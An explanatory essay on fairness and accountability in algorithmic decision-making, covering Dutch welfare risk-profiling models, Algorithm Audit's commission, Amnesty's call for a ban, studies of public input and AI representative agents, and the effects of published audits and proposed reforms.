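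Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) propose a more elaborate tool in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*. They arrange values in a circle, so that neighbours share a motive and opposites tend to conflict. For example, privacy sits next to security and opposite explainability. They break each value into criteria and suggest how to explain these to different stakeholders. They accept that some criteria are mutually exclusive, and they want people with different standpoints to negotiate the conflicts, with the framework as a starting point.

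### A legal test or a vote

The tests in discrimination law are applied in order, so a system can fail before anyone has weighed every concern. If a measure treats groups differently on a prohibited ground, the operator must show that it has a legitimate aim, that it is necessary to achieve that aim, and that the harm is proportionate. Deman (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act only supports this assessment, which remains a matter for existing non-discrimination law.

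The imaginary model has a legitimate aim, since a city may recover money it paid in error. Whether the model is necessary depends on how many errors the city has to find. To find 100 by random selection, it would have to investigate 1,900 people needlessly, out of 2,000 in total. Of those 1,900, 380 would have a migration background, compared with 300 under the model. Random selection is therefore better for that group if 50 errors are enough, but the model is better if the city must find 100, even though it treats that group worst. The last step, proportionality, requires the same comparison of unlike harms that the table does not settle, but a judge has the authority to make it.

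A vote also produces a decision, but the result depends on who may vote. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, too few to win a citywide ballot on their own. If only recipients voted, the other residents who pay for the system would have no say. The two electorates might well disagree. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which benefit recipients fundamentally rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

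With three or more options, a majority may not have a consistent preference. Suppose equal thirds of the voters rank the options like this:

- model, caseworkers, random checks;
- caseworkers, random checks, model;
- random checks, model, caseworkers.

If two-thirds of voters prefer the model to caseworkers, two-thirds prefer caseworkers to random checks, and two-thirds prefer random checks to the model, the winner depends on the order in which the city asks the questions. Voters also don't have to give reasons, so a vote offers little guidance for the next system.

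### The commission on welfare checks

A deliberating panel gives reasons. In 2023, Algorithm Audit asked one which characteristics a city may use to select welfare recipients for a check on whether they are still entitled to their benefits. Algorithm Audit chose Rotterdam's abandoned risk model as the case because journalists had made so much about it public. Rotterdam did not commission the work.

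The panel met in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023, and its advice came out that November. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* ("Risk Profiling for Social Welfare Re-examination"; El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) lists five members: the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, a researcher from the Rotterdam ombudsman's office, an alderman from Tilburg, and academics from Leiden and Groningen.

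The commission concluded that cities may use algorithmic profiling under strict conditions, and that the purpose of the check matters. For example, people with low literacy may make more mistakes on forms. A city would have a better reason to use this information if it wanted to help people correct their forms than if it treated them as suspects. The commission assumed that checks would be strict and stressful, as recipients often experience them, and judged 17 features on that basis, allowing six and ruling out 11. The table gives its reasoning for some of them.

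| Feature | Ruling | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed appointments with the city | Allowed | They can show that a recipient is not co-operating |
| Age | Allowed | People cannot change it, but cities already have reason to exempt those over pension age |
| Postcode, low literacy | Ruled out | Both are proxies for characteristics such as origin |
| ADHD, seeing a psychologist | Ruled out | The law may forbid the use of mental health data |
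| Assertiveness, professional appearance | Ruled out | Officials' judgements of them are subjective |
| Work experience in a sector such as catering | Ruled out | The job market changes, so last year's pattern may not hold |

The commission also allowed four factors: reminders to supply information, participation in work programmes, living arrangements, and a rule that lowers benefits for people who share a home. It ruled out gender, number of children, the reason for an appointment, and the means of contact.

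The argument about age is weak because exempting pensioners spares a group from checks, whereas a risk score can single out young people, as Rotterdam's did on the basis of very few cases. In 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represented welfare clients, had called the use of age discriminatory. El Aazani and colleagues thank the council for contributing to the research, but their commission reached the opposite conclusion.

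The members also objected to Rotterdam's type of model, xgboost, which combines hundreds or thousands of decision trees. The city could tell a recipient only that a certain number of trees had selected them because of their age and others because of their housing, which nobody could realistically contest. A simpler method would let the city say that it had selected everyone in a certain age range with a certain living arrangement. El Aazani and colleagues also advise cities to change their profiles regularly and to keep checking some people at random. Otherwise, a group that the city checks often will supply most of the errors in the data, and the next model will rate that group as even riskier.

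### Who sat on the commission

None of the five members is listed as a welfare recipient, although Algorithm Audit says in European AI Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit* that its commissions include people subjected to the algorithm. Algorithm Audit consulted recipients beforehand, along with their advocates, the city and journalists, and gave the commission a written summary of the problem. Recipients could therefore influence what the members read but had no part in the final judgement.

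Two of the panel's members were ombudsmen, who deal with residents' complaints, so they probably knew a good deal about how checks go wrong. But recipients had not chosen them and could not replace them. The alderman on the panel answered only to voters in Tilburg.

Other Dutch panels rely on experts too. Rotterdam's algorithm advisory council, the Algoritmeadviesraad, consists of academics. Groningen has an independent ethics committee. Its first advice, Gemeente Groningen's *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in* (2023), answered an alderman's question about using data to enforce welfare rules.

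### Rulings that build up like case law

Algorithm Audit calls its collected advice "algoprudence", after jurisprudence. Each case has a reference number and a published statement of the problem, so others can learn from, challenge or reuse the reasoning. A city that wants to use postcodes in a welfare model can look up why a commission rejected them, and would have to explain how its case differs. An earlier commission also objected to postcodes, and to the type of SIM card a person uses, as proxies for ethnicity.

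This could save each city from starting afresh, and it addresses a gap in the law, which rarely specifies which proxies are acceptable. But a court hears opposing parties, its rulings bind them, and the loser can often appeal. Algorithm Audit's advice is not binding, and a recipient who disagrees with its advice on age has nowhere to appeal. The organisation invites challenges, but recipients are less likely than cities or academics to have the time and expertise to write one.

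The comparison with case law also depends on cities treating the advice only as guidance for similar cases. El Aazani and colleagues call their list of features a suggestion and tell organisations to judge each context separately. A city that copied the six permitted features into a model and cited the commission's approval would ignore that instruction.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had already built a model that met several of the commission's conditions. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. From 2019, the city developed the model, Smart Check, to make that decision instead of the caseworker. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025),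 a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project using accounts from officials, critics and clients.

The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and a method designed to make its scores explainable. It did not use gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn any bias in whom officials investigated and what they recorded.

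The city also tested the model for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
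| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures point to bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last to bias against Dutch ones, the kind of conflict that the fairness theorems predict. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was reasonable, but it made the problem look smaller than the third measure would have. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged according to the second measure, and 70% more likely according to the third, which counts only people who could have been wrongly flagged.

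To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The two groups then had almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

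The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

### What the clients' council said

In late 2021 the city presented the project to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," longtime member Anke van der Vliet told the reporters. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that processing so much personal data about every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, the council also objected to age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

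The city removed age and some other features, then carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved it because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. He may be right, but the objection about proportionality did not depend on emotion, and removing features did not address it. Elected city councillors, who learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin, had even less influence at this stage.

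In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and made little difference to how often they were justified. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no side-by-side comparison to settle which method was better.

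The reversal may partly be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, so that it wrongly flagged women about 22% more often. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. This fits the official evaluation, which could not determine whether the model discriminated.

In November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

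openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the model's development. The council did change which features the model used. But it had no power to stop the project, which went on for another 20 months and ended only after the city's own tests gave unclear results. In January 2024 the city abolished the council, saying that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. The decision, published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), promises a replacement and says that the city will consult organisations representing welfare clients in the meantime. It does not mention Smart Check.

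Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased in its own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said the existing process was discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, paperwork and its distrust of clients, but the city had not asked them to decide on any of these.

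### The case for prohibition

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that no panel should approve risk profiling in policing, migration or social security. It calls on governments to ban the practice in these areas, whether a machine or fixed rules produce the profile, and even if a person makes the final decision. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule, and distinguishes this from acting on a person's own behaviour when that behaviour concretely indicates fraud or crime.

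Amnesty's argument follows the steps of the legal test:

1. Data about people reflects past discrimination, so a model trained on it will treat groups differently. Removing ethnicity or postcode does not help, because living arrangements, spending and missed appointments can also act as proxies.
2. Reducing fraud is a legitimate aim, but governments have published little evidence that profiling achieves it. Finding more errors than a random check does not show that fraud has fallen, and many errors are honest mistakes.
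3. Profiling harms people by treating them as suspects because they resemble others who broke a rule. A caseworker who reviews the file afterwards cannot undo this.
4. The harm is therefore out of proportion to the uncertain benefit, and the practice is discriminatory whatever safeguards the operator adds.

The first step directly challenges Algorithm Audit's commission, which allowed both living arrangements and missed appointments, though the commission meant appointments with the city and Amnesty's example is medical appointments. Amnesty bases its scientific claims on 133 peer-reviewed publications, and says it looked for work with more positive findings and consulted experts who held such views.

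The strongest reply is that a city that bans profiling still has to choose whom to investigate, unless it investigates everybody or nobody. Caseworkers have biases too, and at DUO the staff's manual selection produced a larger disparity than the formula did. Random checks treat groups alike, but to find 100 errors, the imaginary city would have to investigate more innocent people in both groups than it would with the model.

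There is also some evidence that profiling can reduce fraud. The UK welfare department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* assessment describes a model that checks requests for advance payments. The department made 1.4 million of these payments in 2024 to 2025, and it says the model "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of fraud involving them. That addresses Amnesty's demand for results beyond a high detection rate. But the department is assessing its own model, and its wording doesn't show how much of the fall other measures caused.

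Amnesty makes a stronger case that operators should have to justify their profiling systems than that no such system could ever be justified. Its examples show that governments have repeatedly used profiling without good evidence, but not that every future system will do more harm than the alternatives. Amsterdam's experience doesn't prove this either, since its problems were partly due to a threshold set too low. Still, the city spent years on a careful attempt and could not demonstrate that its model was fair or useful. It seems reasonable to prohibit a system until its operator has shown, in a test that doesn't affect applicants, that it does better than both caseworkers and random checks, a standard that very few of the systems Amnesty describes would meet.

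### Whether the losers accept the decision

Any panel decision will go against some people, and political scientists call their willingness to accept it as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing from other participants makes this consent more likely.

The study recruited 181 people in the United States through a paid research site and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and views. Another saw a display that placed earlier interviewees on a scale from opposition to support and let participants listen to recordings of those people's experiences. A third group gave the interview and later saw the display, and the fourth did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then saw a result.

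The researchers had staged the results so that every participant lost every time. For those who saw the display, the researchers also chose interviewees whose average view matched the false outcome.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). Participants' views on the policies did not measurably change, so they seem to have trusted the process more without coming to agree with the result.

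The interview made people feel more heard, but it also weakened the display's effect on trust. The estimates imply that the display raised interviewees' trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more and so reacted more strongly to losing. If the same is true of welfare recipients who testify before a panel, those who contribute most may find an unfavourable ruling hardest to accept.

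The display combined real recordings with a fake majority. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but found the process more believable after hearing their own recording. An operator could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made, so people's acceptance of a decision is poor evidence that it was fair. The participants also had little at stake, since the votes changed nobody's wages. Someone whose benefits depend on the ruling may be much less willing to accept it.

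### AI agents that speak for people

Few people can spend months on a panel. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether an AI agent could take part on a person's behalf. Nearly all the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their 746 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each took part in three processes, in random order, to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety:

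- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated for them.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without a debate.

Participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated direct discussion and the representative about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that the representative closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. The representative closed 53% of the gap on the 10-point comparison (0.8 of 1.5 points) and about 40% on ratings during the discussions.

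No participant debated with another human, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a real panel. When asked to imagine choosing between an agent and a discussion with other people, participants split evenly.

The researchers also ran 5,947 debates among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget was to the one each person wanted. If someone wanted to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

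Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less co-operative. Stating preferences in numbers and speaking later also increased their influence. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. A person who knew these tactics or could pay for a better model would therefore have a larger say. In the study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

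Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier set of 1,000 debates, Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies in words, and the agents agreed at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a conflict. But an agent dividing a budget has to spend all of it on the priorities it is given, so it can't reject the project outright. Amsterdam's Participation Council did reject the project it was asked to improve, and it stopped taking part after six months.

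## What happened after audits were published

Most of the auditors described so far could not make anyone act on their findings. Uber disputed the Oxford audit's figures, and Rotterdam had stopped using its welfare model before reporters published their analysis of it. Learning whether an audit changed a system requires testing the system again later, but most audits are still one-off evaluations, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

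### The follow-up to *Gender Shades*

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* audit of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ products in August 2018, using the same portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the three companies the original results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

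| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2017 | Error for all faces, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

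All three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their software within seven months, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. IBM announced a much lower error rate for them, 3.5%, but that figure included only cases where its software's confidence was above 99%.

The table suggests that naming a company makes it act, but cannot prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this test. They did not have the collection of photographs, but the published paper contained enough information to rebuild it.

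*Saving Face* (2020) measured error rates on a different set of photographs, after Raji and Buolamwini had publicly audited Amazon too and the company had updated its product. The gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which neither audit had covered. But Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks, so a public audit may lead a company to fix only the task that the auditors tested.

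These figures measure how often software mislabels a photograph, and nobody checked whether the improvement affected arrests or refusals of service. To make its products less biased, IBM built a new collection of faces from pictures that people had posted on Flickr, without asking them.

In June 2020, during protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its own until Congress regulated the technology. These decisions may well have affected more people than the gains in accuracy did. The audit had helped make the case for them, but their timing suggests that the protests prompted them.

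### Systems that operators abandoned

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 40 campaigns against algorithms. They searched research papers, three databases of AI incidents and the web for cases, and asked activists and academics for more. They chose systems in varied fields with enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped adding cases when further ones added no new themes. Operators had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

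The campaigns tended to go through six stages, though not always in order:

1. Discovery: critics learn that a system exists or does harm.
2. Diagnosis: they gather evidence about it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise the evidence.
4. Dialogue: the operator answers, often by denying the problem at first.
5. Decision: the operator, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the system, drop it or leave it alone.
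6. Death: the operator shuts the system down, and people may seek redress for what it did.

Audits belong mainly to the second stage. Johnson and colleagues call large, targeted audits highly effective, and report that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the use or sale of face recognition. Critics without access to a system had to find other ways to test it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers had nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect their home care. They could do this in advance because the state had published its plans.

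But agencies sometimes acted before they had evidence. Oregon halted a four-year child welfare pilot two weeks after an Associated Press story, and a US senator contacted the department during those two weeks.

The 24 cases don't show that 60% of campaigns succeed, because abandoned systems may be better documented than those that survive. Suppose critics challenge 1,000 systems and operators abandon 100 of them, a rate of 10%. If reporters thoroughly document 90 of the abandoned systems but only 60 of the 900 that survive, a researcher who can study only the well-documented systems will count 90 abandonments in 150 cases, a rate of 60%.

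A study of abandoned systems alone could not show whether audits help, because it would leave out how often surviving systems were audited. If auditors had examined 20 of the 24 abandoned systems and 14 of the 16 survivors, audits would have been about equally common in both groups. Johnson and colleagues include survivors for comparison, but they hand-picked their 40 cases to describe how campaigns unfold, so the cases cannot show how much an audit raises the chance of success.

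The count is also broad, because it treats a product used by dozens of police forces as abandoned if a single force drops it. Withdrawing a system does not always leave people better off, since whatever replaces it may be biased too, as in Amsterdam.

### How findings led to change

Publicity can get decisions changed within days or weeks. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped A-level exams, British exam boards used an algorithm to set the grades. Students protested, lawyers from the non-profit Foxglove challenged the system, and the boards replaced the grades of every affected student with teachers' assessments.

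Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes, including some that Johnson and colleagues had collected. They suggest that this dispute ended quickly because the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible and a cheap alternative was available. The same was true when Twitter users found signs of racial bias in the software that cropped their pictures. Twitter largely stopped using the software and showed the full image instead, as Verma and colleagues recount.

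Courts are much slower. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and when recipients challenged cuts to their budgets, the state called the formula a trade secret. Their ACLU lawyers argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won an injunction, and under a later settlement people whose budgets the formula had cut kept their original amounts. According to Johnson and colleagues, the case took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees. In 2017 the plaintiffs also won a court order to replace the formula, but Idaho had still not fully put the replacement in place when Pi and colleagues wrote in 2026.

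Regulators can force a company to change without each affected person having to sue. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) credits investigations by ProPublica and The Markup with helping to bring about a settlement with the US Justice Department that required Facebook to stop using a tool that chose audiences for housing advertisements. Repeated audits mattered because, as Raji and colleagues point out, they showed that Facebook's advertising still discriminated after the company had said it would stop. But a settlement like this can do little for people who missed a home because they never saw the advertisement, and most of them have no way of knowing that this happened.

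A public body can also stop buying a product. Palo Alto and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur. That protected their residents from future predictions, but Johnson and colleagues record no compensation for past ones. A month after Los Angeles stopped, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of other cities, many previously undisclosed. Another police technology company later bought some of its intellectual property.

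Workers can bargain over a system, though few documented cases start with an audit. Houston's teachers' union negotiated a promise that the district would not dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, but only after a lawsuit gave the union leverage. Bargaining fails if the employer has already signed a contract that prevents it from conceding. Google's employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract, but their protests against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, achieved little because that contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services.

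### What affected people received

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, restoring people to their earlier position, compensating them, and preventing the harm in the first place. Withdrawing a system usually only stops the harm. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the operator left past decisions as they were. They know of no employer that dropped a hiring tool and then looked again at the applicants it had rejected.

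Compensation was rarer still, and could depend on who had sued. Arkansas paid $460,000, with no contribution from the vendor, to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut. Hundreds of others in the same position got nothing. The Netherlands has been more generous, paying €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. It later set up the compensation plan for students whom DUO had profiled.

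The broadest count is in *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI controversies. The company or person responsible made a public statement in 51% of them. Some form of "remedy" followed in 15%, but that category includes fines, which go to governments. Affected people received compensation in 6% of incidents, and the operator or vendor discontinued a product or feature in 4%.

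These percentages are rough. A language model did most of the coding, and it agreed with human coders about actions 87% of the time. If it wrongly found compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases it counted would be errors. On the other hand, the database relies mostly on news reports, so it misses private settlements. It also includes incidents whether or not anyone had audited the system, so it cannot show whether an audit improves a person's chance of being paid.

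### Audits as false reassurance

Some critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that such an audit can excuse the harms it was meant to reduce, because the company gets credit for being examined. Its best example is Google, which had to submit outside assessments of its privacy programme after a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. One assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the period it covered.

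A company can also use its critics' work to promote its products. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police and advertised itself as 100% accurate for all demographic groups "according to the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology". The ACLU had devised its test to criticise such products. The main complaint against Clearview concerns how it obtained its photographs, which an accuracy test does not measure.

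Legally required audits can also mislead if auditors apply the same rule differently. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Srba (2026) reviewed the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act and found significant inconsistencies in the auditors' methods and conclusions. Differences between two platforms' results may therefore reflect differences between their auditors. None of the audits used methods that could assess how a complex recommendation system behaves.

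The German Marshall Fund also cites the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, but this seems to be a different problem. The final report, published in 2020, was scathing and unlikely to have reassured anyone, but Facebook had no obligation to act on it. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, said that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted.

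These cases show that companies can use audits in this way, but nobody seems to have measured how often customers or regulators believe the result.

### Audits that stop at evaluation

Birhane and colleagues think auditors are partly responsible for the lack of change. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments. Most of the academic work focused on evaluating systems for bias. It rarely dealt with how to discover harms, tell the right people about them or organise a response. Among studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstracts.

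Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists have had the most impact, and that audits achieve more when they name a target and make specific demands. The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics, because it sets hundreds of ordinary papers against the work of two of the news organisations best known for auditing, ProPublica and The Markup. An average newspaper investigation might have no more impact than an average paper. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, and journalists often build on it.

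Still, their point about demands fits the cases above. The lawyers in Idaho asked for particular budgets to be restored, while most of the hiring experiments involved no demands on any particular employer.

### Proposals for reform

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes three reforms that Raji wants in the United States: a national system for reporting incidents, a board to certify and oversee auditors, and a right to data through a regulator. Raji and colleagues later reviewed evidence from fields with a longer history of inspection, such as company accounts, food safety and nursing homes. Raji is an auditor and would benefit from some of these reforms, but she and her colleagues are open about where the evidence is weak.

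The main argument for guaranteeing auditors access is precedent. Every audit scheme the review compared gives auditors some confidential information, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse all access. The kind of access also matters, because an AI company could prepare the data it hands over. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place, which suggests that managers prepare for visits they know about. Access does not help if auditors ask the wrong question, as early face recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology showed.

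There is a clear reason to give auditors legal protection, but little direct evidence of its effects. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, and Clearview subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it, so the danger to auditors is real. Raji and colleagues cite no study showing that protection leads to more or better audits, though it is hard to see how it could lead to fewer. They would make protection conditional, so that an auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose their credentials.

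On accreditation, the evidence favours training over licences. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Several studies found that stricter licensing did not improve accountants' work, and another found no average benefit for dental patients. Detailed rules can also encourage auditors to tick boxes.

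The best evidence in the review comes from a two-year randomised trial, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund than when the firms they inspected paid them. Accrediting the auditors of hiring systems in New York would not solve this problem while employers still choose and pay them.

A public register would at least have saved researchers the hundreds of hours they spent looking for New York's audits. Whether publication changes behaviour is less certain. One study found that businesses complied better with food safety rules when they knew that inspectors would publish the results, but other studies found no benefit. Restaurant grading in ten places had problems with inflated and inconsistent grades. A register of AI audits could have the same problems if each auditor decides what counts as a pass.

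There is better evidence for incident reporting. Complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at their next inspection, and reports to the US vaccine database predicted real safety problems. But residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods complain less about problems in their streets, so a regulator that relies only on complaints may neglect those areas. People also cannot report software they do not know about, as New York's weakly enforced hiring law showed, so operators would have to disclose their systems first.

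A duty to respond to audits is the least tested of all, although its absence explains many of the disappointments above. Groves (2024) argues in *Code & conduct* that New York's law failed partly because it makes employers publish biased results but not correct them. Auditors did tell her that some companies had adopted better practices because of the law, though auditors have an interest in believing this.

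The US board that inspects accounting firms keeps certain criticisms secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them. An AI regulator could give operators a similar deadline, but it would need to have the system tested again before accepting that the problem was fixed. It would also have to require operators to review past decisions, because fixing the system would not by itself help the people already harmed.
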